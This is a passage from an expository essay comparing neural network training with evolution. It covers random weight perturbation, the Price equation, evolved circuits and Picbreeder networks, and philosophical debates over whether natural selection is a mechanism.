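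These findings don't rule out useful structure near the pretrained weights, as Dufour and colleagues acknowledge. One of their tests for it is weak. They found no common direction among the noise vectors of the selected variants, but such a direction would be almost undetectable with 7 billion parameters. Even if every selected vector lay three standard deviations along the same useful direction, the cosine similarity between two of them would average only about one in a billion. A guided search might find what random draws miss. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) examines whether a search that learns from earlier scores can find one variant that performs well without a vote.

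### Whether weight noise acts like a bias

Dufour and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect the two kinds of noise to behave alike. If a change to the weights is small, the new output scores are approximately

ℓ(*x*) + σ*J*(*x*)ε

where *J*(*x*) contains the slope of every score with respect to every parameter for the input *x*. To leading order, then, noise in the weights adds something to the scores. They tested the approximation on OLMo-3 7B by looking at places where the noise changed the highest-scoring token, and counting how often the formula predicted the same new token:

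| Noise scale σ | 0.00025 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 97.5% | 89.7% | 75.9% | 47.2% | 25.3% |

The formula works well at 0.001, the scale in most of their experiments. RandOpt used scales up to 0.003, and Gan and Isola measured density at 0.005, where the approximation would probably fail more often than not. The comparison is rough because they measured density in other models.

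Even where the formula is accurate, it doesn't show that the model's internal computation is unchanged. In the thermometer network, raising the weight between h₁ and the output from 1 to 1.1 adds exactly 0.1 × h₁ to the output. This effect is linear, but it comes from changing one identifiable part and appears only when the first thermometer reads higher, whereas a fixed bias would add the same amount for any readings. The direct comparison between the two methods therefore gives better evidence than the formula does that RandOpt doesn't need to change how the model computes its answers.

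### Choosing among abilities that already exist

Selection seems to add very little. The noise vectors contain no information about the task, so any task information added to the pretrained model must come from the choice of variants. Choosing 50 out of 5,000 conveys at most about 400 bits. That may be enough to specify an answer format or a style of working, but hardly enough to specify how to read and solve a word problem. Nearly everything the variants can do must therefore come from the pretrained weights.

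Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different method in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*. They adapted 18 language models by training a single vector per layer, which the model adds to its residual stream. Average accuracy on 17 tasks rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, the same as with low-rank adaptation, which trains far more parameters. Because the added vector is the same for every input, only the original weights can distinguish one question from another.

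This doesn't prove that the model already had each ability, because the models could also learn an arbitrary letter cipher through constant vectors, and pretraining can't have supplied that. OLMo-2 7B provides stronger evidence that these small changes work only once pretraining has prepared the ability. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, a constant vector raised its accuracy on text classification from 57% to 86%. On science questions, the adapted model did no better than always giving the most frequent answer until it had been pretrained on 105 billion tokens.

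Gröger and colleagues then repeated the random search, with 300 draws per noise scale. For GSM8K, it found variants that still helped on new questions in 12 of the 18 models. They also tried nine behaviours, such as answering in a certain language or format, and measured how far they could scale or rotate the trained vectors before half the effect disappeared. Random search succeeded in none of the cases where this region was narrowest and in 17% of those where it was widest. This suggests that random changes can succeed where pretraining has left a wide region of effective vectors, although even there the search failed in most cases.

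### What is inside the selected variants

The experiments with random variants mostly measure behaviour. No study seems to have traced circuits or attention heads inside RandOpt's selected variants to see which mechanisms changed.

Park and colleagues came closer with Qwen2.5 1.5B, which they trained with an evolution strategy to judge whether it knows the answer to a factual question. Their measure of this ability is 0 when the model's judgements are unrelated to whether its answers are right, and training raised it from 0.20 to 0.93. Applying only the largest 10% of the weight changes to the original model raised it to 0.75, achieving about three quarters of the full improvement. They suggest that the model may contain a specialised subnetwork.

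Some concentration is expected, however, because an evolution strategy builds its changes by adding up normally distributed noise. In a normal distribution, the largest tenth of the values accounts for about 44% of the total squared size. Three quarters is more than that, but a tenth of the model is about 150 million weights. We can't tell from the size of the changes alone what these weights do or whether they work together as a part.

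Researchers have studied ordinary, gradient-based fine-tuning in more detail. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which fine-tuning strengthened the mechanism a model already used to track objects in a text, rather than building a new one. If RandOpt works similarly, its variants should depend on the same heads and neurons as the original model, and ablating those components should harm every variant. A variant that still performed well after the ablation would be evidence that random changes had found a different mechanism.

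## Evolved circuits and networks

RandOpt selects only once, whereas evolution selects repeatedly, with each round's survivors supplying slightly altered copies for the next. If selecting for performance made systems hard to decompose, the effect should be clearest in systems produced by repeated selection. Researchers have evolved circuits and networks on chips, in simulations and on a public website, and some are far easier to decompose than others.

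### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that splits any change in a population's average into two terms. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes it as

Δθ̄ = Cov(*w*, θ) + E(*w*Δθ)

Here θ is a trait of each variant, such as one weight of a network, and θ̄ is its average over the population. The relative fitness *w* is a variant's growth divided by the average growth, so a variant with *w* = 2 doubles its share. The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when variants with higher trait values tend to be fitter. The expected value is the transmission term, which is the average change in the trait from parent to copy, weighted by the parent's fitness.

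Suppose a population of thermometer networks varies only in the weight from h₁ to the output, which should be 1:

| Variant | Weight | Share before | *w* | Share after | Change in copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 25% | 0.4 | 10% | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 50% | 1.0 | 50% | −0.02 |
| C | 1.0 | 25% | 1.6 | 40% | −0.05 |

The average weight starts at 0.8. The new shares with the old weights would give an average of 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.86, so the selection term is 0.06. Imperfect copying contributes 0.5 × (−0.02) + 0.4 × (−0.05) = −0.03. The average therefore rises by 0.03, to 0.83.

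The equation holds for every population because it only rearranges the definition of a change in an average. LaGatta (2022), in *The Mathematics of Evolution*, reports that Nowak and Highfield criticised it as a tautology and that Frank considers this a strength. LaGatta holds that the framework gives no biological insight until someone adds a model or data. The calculation above would be the same if θ were the thickness of a snail's shell, so it gives no information about internal structure, including whether h₁ is a separable part.

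### When mutation and selection follow the gradient

Frank rewrites the selection term as a slope multiplied by a variance. In the example, fitness rises by 0.6 for every 0.2 of weight, so the slope is 3. The variance of the weight is 0.02, and the product is again 0.06. Gradient descent multiplies a slope by a step size, and in a population, the variance takes the place of the step size. As the variants become more alike, the slope fitted across them approaches the gradient at a single point.

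With many traits, Frank's general form is

Δθ = **M***f* + *b* + ξ

where *f* contains the slopes, **M** rescales them (in a population, it is the table of variances and covariances), *b* is any systematic change that doesn't come from selection, and ξ is noise. Frank obtains natural selection, stochastic gradient descent and many other algorithms by filling in these terms differently.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved a more specific result about a single network. Their procedure adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to every parameter, then compares the loss *U* before and after. It always accepts a mutation that lowers the loss, and accepts one that raises the loss by Δ*U* with probability e^(−βΔ*U*). Otherwise it restores the old parameters. The number β sets how strict the procedure is.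 When σ is very small, the parameters *x* follow

d*x*/d*t* = −(βσ²/2)∇*U* + noise

Averaged over many runs from the same starting point, the noise disappears. What remains is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2.

The procedure follows the gradient on average without calculating it, because small mutations come in equally likely opposite pairs and the procedure rejects the harmful one slightly more often. In the gradient descent example at the start, the weight from h₁ to the output was 0.8 and the slope of the error was −0.196. Suppose each mutation raises or lowers this weight by 0.001, with β = 100. The procedure always accepts an increase. A decrease raises the error by about 0.000196, so the procedure accepts it 98.06% of the time. The average move is (0.001 − 0.9806 × 0.001)/2, or about 0.0000097, close to the 0.0000098 given by the formula.

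A single mutation here is about a hundred times larger than the average move. If the slope stayed the same, the steady drift would take roughly ten thousand steps to match the random wandering.

Whitelam and colleagues also consider the strictest case, in which the procedure never accepts a mutation that raises the loss. The average path then follows the gradient's direction, but the step length no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

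They checked the mathematics by training networks to reproduce a sine wave. In a network with 90 parameters, the average of 1,000 evolved runs closely followed gradient descent, with some discrepancy in the largest weights. In a deeper network with 7,489 parameters, the average of 100 runs was essentially the network that gradient descent produced. In a third experiment, with β = 1,000, individual runs looked little like the gradient descent path, although their average followed it. A researcher who takes an evolved network apart is studying one of those individual runs, and the average may be a network that no run produced.

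### Where the correspondence fails

Evolution differs from the usual training of neural networks in its noise. The noise in stochastic gradient descent comes from the choice of training examples, which can push several weights together. If every example pushes one weight twice as far as another, every noisy step does too, whereas mutations push the two weights independently. Step sizes also differ, and programmers have developed many variants of gradient descent because such details affect the result. When mutations are of a realistic size, the curvature of the loss also affects evolution, while a plain gradient step ignores it.

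Natural populations are more complicated because many variants coexist, sexual reproduction recombines them, and the population itself changes which variants are fit. The correspondence can be extended to many simultaneous mutations with recombination, but only if mutations are infinitesimally small and the fitness function stays fixed.

Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that the acceptance rule of Whitelam and colleagues comes from statistical physics and is "scientifically inert" for biologists. He also argues that Frank's law can classify an optimisation algorithm but can't tell us which evolutionary process, if any, would carry it out. Grimmer starts instead from an asexual population with continuous traits and divides it into subpopulations. He proves that stochastic gradient descent and several more elaborate methods are faithful simulations of evolution if their noise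 satisfies, approximately,

**W** = μ²**I** − (**V**_next − **V**_now)

where μ² is the variance that mutation adds in each generation, **V** is the variance within a subpopulation, and **W** is the variance of the random drift in its average. For one trait, if mutation adds 0.04 and the variance within the subpopulation grows by 0.01, the drift must have a variance of 0.03. Adam, the optimiser behind many large models, fits only after a change to its momentum term.

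These results give no reason to expect that small mutations of a fixed set of weights, selected for a fixed goal, produce a different kind of network than gradient descent does. They provide little evidence about more elaborate kinds of evolution. Whitelam and colleagues exclude methods that also change the wiring, and the experiments described next involve evolving wiring, strings of bits, changing goals or selection by human taste.

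### A chip that tells two tones apart

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, evolved a circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulation. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, in which a string of bits configures the cells and their connections. Thompson used a corner of 10 × 10 cells, configured by 1,800 bits (18 per cell). The circuit had to give one output for a 1 kHz tone and the other for a 10 kHz tone. It had no clock or external components, so it had no ready-made way to measure time.

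In slides that share the paper's title, McDaniel lists the settings. Each generation had 50 strings. The best survived unchanged, and the other 49 were offspring of strings chosen by rank, with the fittest producing on average twice as many offspring as the median. Two parents exchanged segments with a probability of 0.7, and each bit flipped with a probability of 0.0015, or 2.7 flips per string on average.

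After about 3,500 generations, or roughly 175,000 tests, evolution had produced a circuit that distinguished the tones well, from about 10^542 possible strings. Testing 175,000 random strings would probably have found a working circuit only if about one string in 175,000 encoded one. Accumulated selection can therefore find designs that random guessing has little chance of finding, and its success needn't be due to good designs being common among random strings.

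Thompson tested which cells mattered by holding them at constant values, a form of ablation. Holding many of them constant had no effect, but some cells affected the circuit's performance even though no chain of connections led from them to the cells that produced the output. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) likewise notes that parts that looked unnecessary were essential.

If the wiring diagram is right, those cells must have influenced the others by a physical route that the diagram leaves out, perhaps the shared power supply. An engineer who divided the circuit according to its connections would have discarded necessary parts. The ablations separated the cells that mattered from those that didn't, so the circuit isn't beyond analysis, but the diagram couldn't show how the cells interacted.

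Selection could favour circuits that used hidden physical properties of the silicon only because Thompson scored each circuit by its behaviour on the physical chip. In a simulator that modelled only the logic, those properties could not have affected the score. Neural networks resemble the simulated case because every influence between their units passes through the programmed operations. A trained network may still be tangled, but its description includes all of its connections.

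### Changing goals and costly connections

Evolved circuits can also be modular. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved simulated logic circuits, some for a fixed goal and others for goals that kept changing but shared subgoals. For example, the goal could alternate between "(*a* XOR *b*) and (*c* XOR *d*)" and "(*a* XOR *b*) or (*c* XOR *d*)". Circuits evolved for a fixed goal were usually not modular, but those evolved for alternating goals had separate modules for the shared subgoals.

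When the goal switches, a circuit with one module for each XOR has to change only how it combines the modules' results. A circuit that mixes all four inputs from the start may need changes throughout, so its descendants fall behind after every switch. Selection in any one generation rewards only performance on the current goal, but modular circuits gain an advantage because a few mutations are enough to adapt them to the next one.

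This explanation requires an environment whose demands divide into recurring parts. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, found that modules can evolve even when the goal stays fixed, if selection also penalizes connections. They evolved small networks that had to detect patterns on the left and right halves of an eight-pixel "retina" and combine the two results. Networks selected for both performance and few connections were more modular than those selected for performance alone.

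A connection between the halves is useless until the network has recognised the pattern in each, so a network under pressure to use fewer connections can drop it. Selection for performance alone does not remove harmless connections, and random mutation keeps adding them. Researchers later pruned image classifiers for a similar reason before measuring their modularity.

In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues extended the result to modules built from smaller modules. Without a connection cost, their simulated networks did not become hierarchical, even when the task was hierarchical. With a connection cost, the networks became modular and hierarchical, performed better, and adapted faster to new environments. Hierarchy helped them adapt even when the researchers controlled for modularity.

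Training a language model on text involves many tasks with shared subtasks, which somewhat resembles the changing goals that led to modularity in evolved networks, but the tasks are mixed together instead of alternating over long periods. Standard training doesn't directly penalize connections, though weight decay mildly penalizes large weights. The sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues trained had a strict limit on the number of connections, and their small circuits suggest that limiting connections can favour separable mechanisms under gradient descent as well as under evolution.

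### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares evolved and trained networks that produce the same output. The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture is the output of a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. A visitor saw 15 pictures, chose one or more as parents, and got a new generation of mutated offspring. Anyone could publish a picture for others to breed from.

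The mutations came from an algorithm called NEAT, which starts with small networks, changes their weights, and occasionally adds units and connections. It also chooses each unit's activation function from a list that includes waves and bell curves, which can produce symmetry. For example, a unit that computes 2e^(−*x*²) − 1 gives 0.56 at both *x* = 0.5 and *x* = −0.5, so any later unit that receives *x* only through this one responds identically on the left and right sides.

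Kumar and colleagues took images of a skull, a butterfly and an apple from the site and trained a second network to reproduce each. They converted each evolved network into an equivalent one with ordinary layers, then trained a second network with the same layers from random weights, for 100,000 steps on all the pixels of a 256 × 256 image. The resulting pictures looked the same as the originals.

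Because the input is only a position in the picture, each inner unit's activation can also be drawn as a picture. In the evolved skull network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. This network has only 24 distinct activation patterns. In the trained network, the units show irregular patches that look little like a skull, and the two sides match only in the output layer, after 12 layers.

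Changing one weight at a time gave a similar contrast. In the evolved networks, a single change could widen the skull's mouth, close one of its eyes or swing the apple's stem, while the rest of the picture stayed coherent. In the trained networks, such changes mostly distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. A change that altered the apple's size also altered its stem.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' organisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means a network handles one concept with several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" means pieces that should be independent interfere with one another. The opposite is a unified factored representation, where each concept has a single piece of its own.

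A fractured network can still have separable parts. The first thermometer network is fractured because it handles a single idea, the size of a gap, with two units, h₁ and h₂, yet these units are fully separable. Likewise, the networks in which Csordás and colleagues found two separate adders were fractured but easy to divide. Entanglement, as between the apple's size and stem, is the property that threatens decomposition.

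Pictures of single units could be misleading if the trained network were orderly along directions that combine several units. Kumar and colleagues redrew its activations along the main directions in which they vary, but they looked only slightly tidier. They also changed weights along random directions, a test that doesn't treat units as the network's parts, and the evolved skull again changed coherently while the trained one didn't. Trained networks that used only the thermometer network's activation function, a standard choice, were also disorderly.

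A fractured network and an orderly one can give the same outputs but respond differently to interventions, like the two thermometer networks. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this difference in terms of equivalence.

### How fair the comparison is

Three pictures are a small sample, and they are among the notable successes of Picbreeder, where visitors found thousands of interesting images. Kumar and colleagues judged order mainly by looking at activations and weight changes, without a numerical score for fracture. They picked examples that showed each method at its best and published the full set so that others could check. They also cite a broader 2018 study by Huizinga, Stanley and Clune, which found that orderly networks were common on Picbreeder, though two of those three researchers also worked on the 2025 paper.

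Later papers still rely on Picbreeder for their orderly networks. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) recreates the butterfly comparison, and *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) studies the loss of old abilities when a network learns new ones.

The networks' layouts also did not suit the two methods equally well. Evolution built its wiring and weights together in small steps, while gradient descent started with a layout that had many more possible connections and random weights throughout. Kumar and colleagues tried training the skull network with its original sparse wiring, but all three attempts got stuck before reproducing the picture, so they had no successfully trained network with the same connections to compare.

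A network's layout seems to matter a good deal. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find compositional solutions, which build the picture from reusable pieces, but only within a narrow range of depths and connection densities. Gradient descent therefore doesn't inevitably produce disorder on this kind of task. The paper leaves out convolutional networks and transformers because it isn't clear what a compositional solution would look like in them.

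The way people chose the pictures may explain even more. They favoured regular shapes long before the skull appeared. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors between the 20th and 36th generations, and later generations built on it. People also had a reason to keep breeding from networks whose offspring looked good. This favours networks that change coherently when a weight changes, which is almost the same quality that the weight tests measure. Training by gradient descent did not select for this quality, because the score depended only on matching one finished picture.

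*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with the choices made by vision-language models, which process both pictures and text. One run produced a cruder skull. When the researchers added values between −1 and 1 to each weight in its network, the picture changed fairly smoothly and mostly still resembled a skull. The network was much less fractured than the trained one Kumar and colleagues examined, but it had no neat controls for the mouth or eyes. This suggests that networks can avoid the worst disorder without human choosers, though people may have contributed to the tidiest results. The evidence comes from only one skull, and the models may share some human taste because they learned from human pictures and descriptions.

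The two networks also faced different tasks. The skull was whatever the evolved network happened to draw, not a target set in advance, so that network was guaranteed to contain a compact way of generating it. The trained network had to reproduce the same picture from its pixels, including small irregularities that were by-products of the evolved network's design. A fairer test would compare how well each method reproduces pictures that neither had produced.

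Extending the result to language models is more speculative. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, from 2020, correctly added pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. They acknowledge that its arithmetic may have become unified, or that it may just have covered more cases. Such tests can't distinguish the two because, like looking at the skull, they examine only the output and not the structure that produced it.

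They also count Claude's approximate route for adding 36 and 59 as a sign of fracture. But Claude reuses some of its addition features outside arithmetic, which a thoroughly fractured model shouldn't do. Large models probably contain both shared and duplicated mechanisms, but the skulls don't show the proportion of each.

### The same kind of search under different conditions

Comparing the two skulls cannot show whether evolution itself produces more orderly networks than gradient descent, because too many other things differ. Experiments that keep an evolutionary search but change what it rewards are more informative.

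Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Woolley and Stanley (2011), who used NEAT to evolve networks to match fixed Picbreeder images. These networks needed more units and connections than the originals, which people had found without a target. Extra size is only indirect evidence of fracture, and copying another network's picture may have been a handicap here too. Still, the algorithm that produced the tidy skull produced bloated networks when given a target. Kumar and colleagues therefore suspect that open-ended search matters more than NEAT, and they avoid claiming that every use of gradient descent leads to fracture.

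Kashtan and Alon and Clune and colleagues also used variation and selection on both sides of their comparisons, so evolution itself can't explain the differences in modularity they found.

Knowing that a system survived selection is therefore not enough to predict whether it can be divided into parts with separate functions. Better predictors are what the selection rewarded, whether the goal changed, how heavily connections were penalized and what earlier versions the system was built from. Even with this information, researchers still have to examine and test the particular circuit. Philosophers of biology disagree about the separate question of whether selection itself should count as a mechanism.

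## Natural selection as a mechanism or as a filter on populations

Biologists often call natural selection a mechanism. *Problems for Natural Selection as a Mechanism* (Havstad, 2011) points out that Darwin called it a principle, a power and a process in the first edition of *On the Origin of Species*, but never a mechanism. Philosophers disagree about whether natural selection is a mechanism or only a filter on populations, and a single episode of evolution can seem to fit both descriptions.

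### One drought, described twice

In 1977 a drought on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major killed most of the medium ground finches. Peter and Rosemary Grant and their colleagues found that birds with deeper beaks survived more often. These birds could crack the large, hard seeds that remained after small ones became scarce. The next generation also had deeper beaks on average.

One can explain this bird by bird. A finch picks up a seed, its jaw muscles press the beak against the shell, and the shell either cracks or doesn't. Birds that get enough food survive and breed, and their chicks grow similar beaks. Every step involves identifiable parts, and someone could change one to see what follows. For example, scattering soft seeds over the island would remove much of the advantage of a deep beak without altering any bird's beak.

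The other explanation counts birds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 finches have deep beaks and 500 have shallow ones, and that 20% of the first kind and 10% of the second survive. That leaves 100 deep-beaked and 50 shallow-beaked birds, so the share with deep beaks rises from a half to two thirds. Pérez-González and Luque, in *Evolutionary Causes as Mechanisms*, give the standard formula for such a change:

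Δ*p* = *p* × (*w*\* − *w̄*)/*w̄*

Here *p* is the variant's share of the population, *w*\* is its fitness (in this case its survival rate), and *w̄* is the average fitness. The calculation is 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.15)/0.15, or about 0.167. The formula has no terms for seeds or muscles, so the answer would be the same if a disease had killed the same birds.

### Whether selection has the parts of a mechanism

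Skipper and Millstein (2004), in *Thinking About Evolutionary Mechanisms*, compared natural selection with the two leading definitions of a mechanism. Machamer, Darden and Craver define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly lead from a starting condition to a final one. Glennan defines it as a complex system whose parts produce its behaviour through interactions that follow stable generalisations. Skipper and Millstein concluded that neither definition fits natural selection, although they thought mechanistic philosophy could provide a better one.

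They objected that selection lacks the organisation both definitions require, and that neither definition captures how one stage of selection leads to the next. The finches, for example, have no fixed arrangement, unlike the pins of a lock. Many also died because there was too little to eat, and a lack of food is neither an activity nor an interaction.

Skipper and Millstein also thought natural selection was too irregular to fit Machamer, Darden and Craver's definition of a mechanism. If a hundred identical populations of finches went through the same drought, they would probably not all end up with the same distribution of beaks. With 500 deep-beaked and 500 shallow-beaked birds in each population, chance hardly affects which kind has more survivors. With ten of each and the same survival rates, deep-beaked survivors outnumber shallow-beaked ones in about 62% of populations, shallow-beaked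 survivors outnumber deep-beaked ones in about 16%, and the rest are ties.

Benjamin Barros responded in 2008 by requiring less regularity of mechanisms. He allowed them to be stochastic, producing their results only with some probability, and called them biased if that probability is above 50%. Natural selection then has to work the same way only more than half of the time, and even the groups of twenty finches meet that standard.

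Pérez-González and Luque doubt that selection is irregular. Population geneticists usually treat selection as deterministic and attribute the variation in outcomes to genetic drift, the effect of chance on which members of a finite population reproduce. Dobzhansky and Pavlovsky tested this in 1957 by founding ten populations of fruit flies with about 4,000 flies each and ten with about 20. The environments were much the same, but the frequencies of two chromosome types diverged more among the populations with few founders. If drift explains the divergence, the objection about regularity is much weaker against selection, though it still applies to drift.

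Pérez-González and Luque have a different objection to Barros, who described selection as a mechanism with two levels. In his main example, the individual level is crabs crushing snails with high-spired shells more easily than those with low spires, and the population level is low-spired shells becoming more common. Pérez-González and Luque argue that a mechanism is supposed to explain a phenomenon through smaller parts, and that if the parts of the upper level are themselves populations, Barros has only described one state of a population following another. The formula for the finches has the same limitation.

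Phyllis Illari and Jon Williamson, who also defended selection as a mechanism in 2010, started from its function, which they took to be producing adaptations. They counted anything that contributes to that function as a part, including organisms, populations and cells, and they included reproduction and recombination among the activities. Lane DesAutels later used their approach to answer the objection that selection is too irregular to be a mechanism. Protein synthesis, a standard example of a mechanism, makes many different proteins by roughly the same steps, so he requires the process to be regular but not the product.

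Selection doesn't always produce adaptations, however. Pérez-González and Luque repeat an example from the biologist Richard Lewontin, in which a mutation doubles the number of eggs an insect lays but the larvae have a limited food supply. Mutants contribute twice as many larvae as other insects, so the mutation spreads. Once every insect has it, twice as many young larvae compete for the same food, and there are no more adults than before. The population is no better suited to its environment, and food shortages may make it more likely to die out. Someone who considers selection a mechanism could reply that a mechanism need not perform its function every time, but would then need another reason for treating adaptation as the function of selection.

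Havstad objects that no general description of selection is specific enough to describe a mechanism. Barros's only general diagram of selection was for populations. When Havstad added one for individuals, it also fitted a sieve that retains particles of a certain size and a person picking black marbles out of a bowl.

Havstad contrasts this with gene expression, the process by which cells use genes to make proteins. Biologists can identify DNA, RNA and proteins by their chemistry, whatever role they play in the process. Selection is more like respiration, which mammals do with lungs, fish with gills and insects with openings called spiracles. A general mechanism of respiration would consist only of something that respires and something that gets respired, which explains nothing. Similarly, seeds, crabs and antibiotics have little in common as agents of selection except that they select. According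 to Havstad, more research won't fill in the missing details, because the cases vary so much.

Havstad accepts that particular cases, such as crabs preying on snails, have mechanisms. In *The Many Mechanisms of Natural Selection*, Glennan distinguishes three claims that he thinks the debate has confused: that processes of natural selection are mechanistic, that natural selection is a type of mechanism, and that explanations by natural selection are mechanistic. Havstad's argument counts against the second claim but not the first. The drought supports the first claim because birds and seeds interact mechanically, but the formula shows that an explanation by selection can leave those interactions out.

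Some of the disagreement also comes from different uses of "natural selection." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* distinguishes Darwin's whole process, which includes variation and inheritance, from a narrower use in which selection is only one element. The Price equation, for instance, has a separate term for inheritance. Parts are easier to identify in the whole process than in selection alone.

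### A cause or a summary of many causes

In the example with invented numbers, each of the 850 finch deaths had causes, such as hunger or disease. Mohan Matthen and André Ariew argued in 2002 that natural selection is a statistical summary of what happens to individuals, not an additional cause. On their view, saying that selection raised the share of deep beaks reports the overall result of individual births and deaths.

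Those who defend selection as a cause often define causes as things one can change to alter an outcome. Dobzhansky and Pavlovsky changed the number of founding flies, and the outcomes became more varied, though no individual fly had to be of a different kind. Population size is a property of the whole population, so it seems to be a population-level cause. One can also intervene on selection, for example by scattering soft seeds.

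Supporters of the statistical view reply that the connection between population size and variation is mathematical. Small samples of coin tosses vary more than large ones, just as small populations of flies do, and nobody thinks the size of a sample acts on the coins. Scattering seeds is a physical intervention, but it works by feeding individual birds. Both sides expect the same results from these experiments, so the results can't settle whether the population-level description identifies a cause beyond those acting on individuals.

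### What a reading test explains

Even if selection is a cause, it may explain less than people often suppose. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober describes a classroom that admits only children who pass a reading test. The test explains why everyone in the room can read, but it doesn't explain why any particular child can, which depends on how that child learned. A different test would have put different children in the room without changing which children could read.

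Sober thinks natural selection works like the test. It explains why deep beaks became common among the finches, while inheritance and development explain why a particular finch has one. Martínez and Moya (2011), in *Selection and Multi-Level Causation*, call this the negative view, because it treats selection as a filter on variants that other processes produce.

Karen Neander objected that Sober's classroom has only one test, whereas natural selection is cumulative. What survives in one generation affects which variants can arise in the next. *Individualism and Evolutionary Psychology* illustrates her argument with a species in which every organism has one parent. Its gene sequence changes from A1, B1, C1 to A2, B2, C2, one mutation at a time, and selection spreads each mutation through the whole population before the next one occurs. The final sequence produces trait T. Development explains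 how an organism with this sequence gets T, and reproduction explains how it got the sequence from its parent. *Individualism and Evolutionary Psychology* presents the causal explanation as more complete with each step back, and Neander thinks it should include the history of selection.

Selection can greatly shorten the wait for a trait that needs two mutations by spreading the first one. Suppose 10,000 organisms are born in each generation, and each birth has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the second mutation. If one organism in a thousand carries the first mutation, only about ten births per generation can produce an organism with both, and the expected wait is 100,000 generations. If selection has already spread the first mutation to every organism, the expected wait is 100 generations. Drift could also spread the first mutation, but if it has no effect on reproduction and one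 organism in a thousand carries it, it has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of spreading to the whole population.

*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) sides with Neander but notes that Sober agrees that adaptations arise through cumulative selection. In his 1995 reply, Sober maintained that selection explains how common traits are but not why individuals have them. An organism with trait T has it because its parent passed on the genes, and the parent would have passed on the same genes even if organisms without those genes had also survived.

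According to *What selection can and cannot explain* (Helgeson, 2013), Sober denied only that selection can explain why an organism has its traits "rather than the very same individual having different traits". Whether he is right depends partly on what makes an organism the individual it is. If a finch could not have had other parents, it would never have existed under a different history of selection, so there would be no shallow-beaked version of the same finch to compare it with. Someone who asks only why the bird now eating a seed has a deep beak, whichever bird that might have been, can reasonably cite selection. Neander's argument about new variants is sound whether or not a finch could have had other parents, because it concerns which combinations of genes appear in the population.

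### Whether selection acts on separate traits

Biologists who speak of selection for deep beaks assume that beak depth is a separate trait. Stephen Jay Gould and Lewontin criticised this kind of assumption in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). They objected to biologists who divide an organism into traits, propose a purpose for each one, and replace any proposal that fails with another of the same kind. Their title refers to the tapering spaces between the arches that support the domes of St Mark's in Venice. The spaces have elaborate mosaics, but they exist because putting a dome on rounded arches creates them. Gould and Lewontin similarly describe the human chin as a product of two interacting areas of growth in the jaw, so selection may never have shaped it as a separate trait.

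The use of a part can also change, so knowing where it came from doesn't settle what it does now. The bones of the mammalian ear, for example, were once jaw bones. Gould and Elisabeth Vrba would call a trait an adaptation only for the purpose for which selection first favoured it, but Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, question why the first of many selection pressures should have special status.

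Lewontin did think organisms could adapt trait by trait under certain conditions. One condition is quasi-independence, which he described in 1978. A trait must be able to change in many ways, so that at least some of those changes do not alter other traits in ways that cancel the benefit. This is a looser version of Woodward's requirement that parts be independently changeable.

Suppose selection favours deeper beaks with a slope of 1 and narrower beaks with a slope of −0.3. Depth and width each have a variance of 1, and because many genes affect both, they have a covariance of 0.8. If these figures describe inherited variation, the average changes in one generation are

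- depth: 1 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.3) = 0.76
- width: 0.8 × 1 + 1 × (−0.3) = 0.5

Beaks get wider although selection directly favours narrower ones, so a biologist who assumed that wide beaks were an advantage would be wrong.

The traits are still quasi-independent, because some finches have deep, narrow beaks. If the slope for width were −0.8, depth would increase by 0.36 and width would stay the same. But with a covariance of 1, selection could not change one trait without changing the other by the same amount.

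In an earlier paper, *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974), Lewontin argued that when causes interact, there may be no correct way to divide the result among them. If two people each lay bricks, counting the bricks shows how much of the wall each built, but if one mixes mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to measure their shares by comparing the amounts of mortar and brick.

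Suppose the force of a finch's bite is the depth of its beak multiplied by the strength of its jaw muscles, in arbitrary units. If depth rises from 1 to 2 and strength from 1 to 3, force rises from 1 to 6. If depth changes first, it adds 1 and strength adds the other 4. If strength changes first, it adds 2 and depth adds the other 3. Depth therefore accounts for either a fifth or three fifths of the increase, depending on the order. One can average the two figures, but the average is only a convention for dividing up the increase.

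Lewontin's main target was the practice of dividing up the variation in a population. Suppose depth is 1 or 2 equally often and, independently, strength is 1 or 3:

| Birds with strong muscles | Variance due to depth | Variance due to strength | Variance due to their interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 64% | 7% |
| 90% | 69% | 28% | 3% |

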